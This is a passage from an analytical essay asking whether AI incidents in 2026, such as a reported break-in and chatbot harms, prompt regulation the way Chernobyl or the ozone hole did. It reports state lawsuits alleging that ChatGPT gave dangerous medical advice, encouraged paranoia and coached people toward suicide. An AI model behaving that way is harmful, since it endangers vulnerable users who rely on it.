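The conditions fit what happened, since regional authorities acted and no international treaty followed. But this is weak support, because five conditions drawn from a few well-known cases could be made to fit many outcomes after the fact. The 2011 Fukushima accident does suggest that severity isn't enough, since it had the same top rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding plan.

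Preparation can take a long time. Scientists warned in 1974 that certain industrial chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, but the chemical industry resisted regulation for a decade. The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 led to a treaty in 1987. By then, the UN already had a framework for negotiations, and DuPont, which manufactured the chemicals, had profitable substitutes.

Sceptics of warning shots conclude that an event mostly helps proposals that are already prepared, which may not address its cause. Companies have plenty of staff to write proposals, so theirs are often among the first. People can also treat an event as a reason to build more. Branch notes that after the July break-in, the industry quickly announced partnerships to improve cyber defence. These partnerships are useful, but they leave companies to decide how much risk the public should bear.

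The events of 2026 partly support both sides. The break-in changed companies' behaviour and some politicians' positions faster than years of argument had. But it mainly sped up measures that people had already written, and in early December the strongest of these were still recommendations or requests to a court. Supporters of danger signals can reasonably ask for more time, since the reforms after Three Mile Island also took longer than four months, but that argument holds only if the next incident is no worse than the last.

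### Did any diffuse harm draw a similar response?

The closest case is harm from chatbots. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI when California filed its suit, according to AP's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Those states say that ChatGPT hurts children, gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves. OpenAI says it has built protections for children and will keep improving the model. CalMatters reports that Newsom signed dozens of bills in September to protect groups including children, workers and people living near data centres.

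So lawmakers and prosecutors do act on harms that are spread over many people. But the states' lawsuits describe things a chatbot told someone, which a transcript can show. A small rise in depression across all users would leave no such evidence, so a state would struggle to sue over it.

The response to job losses was weaker. By June, the employment gap for young workers in AI-exposed jobs had reached 19%, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, listed serious economic disruption among AI's main risks. But he proposed three steps that would not help a graduate find a first job: evaluators inside companies, coordination among developers in democratic countries, and cooperation between governments. The gradual loss of professional skill prompted none of the pauses, lawsuits or pledges of these six months.
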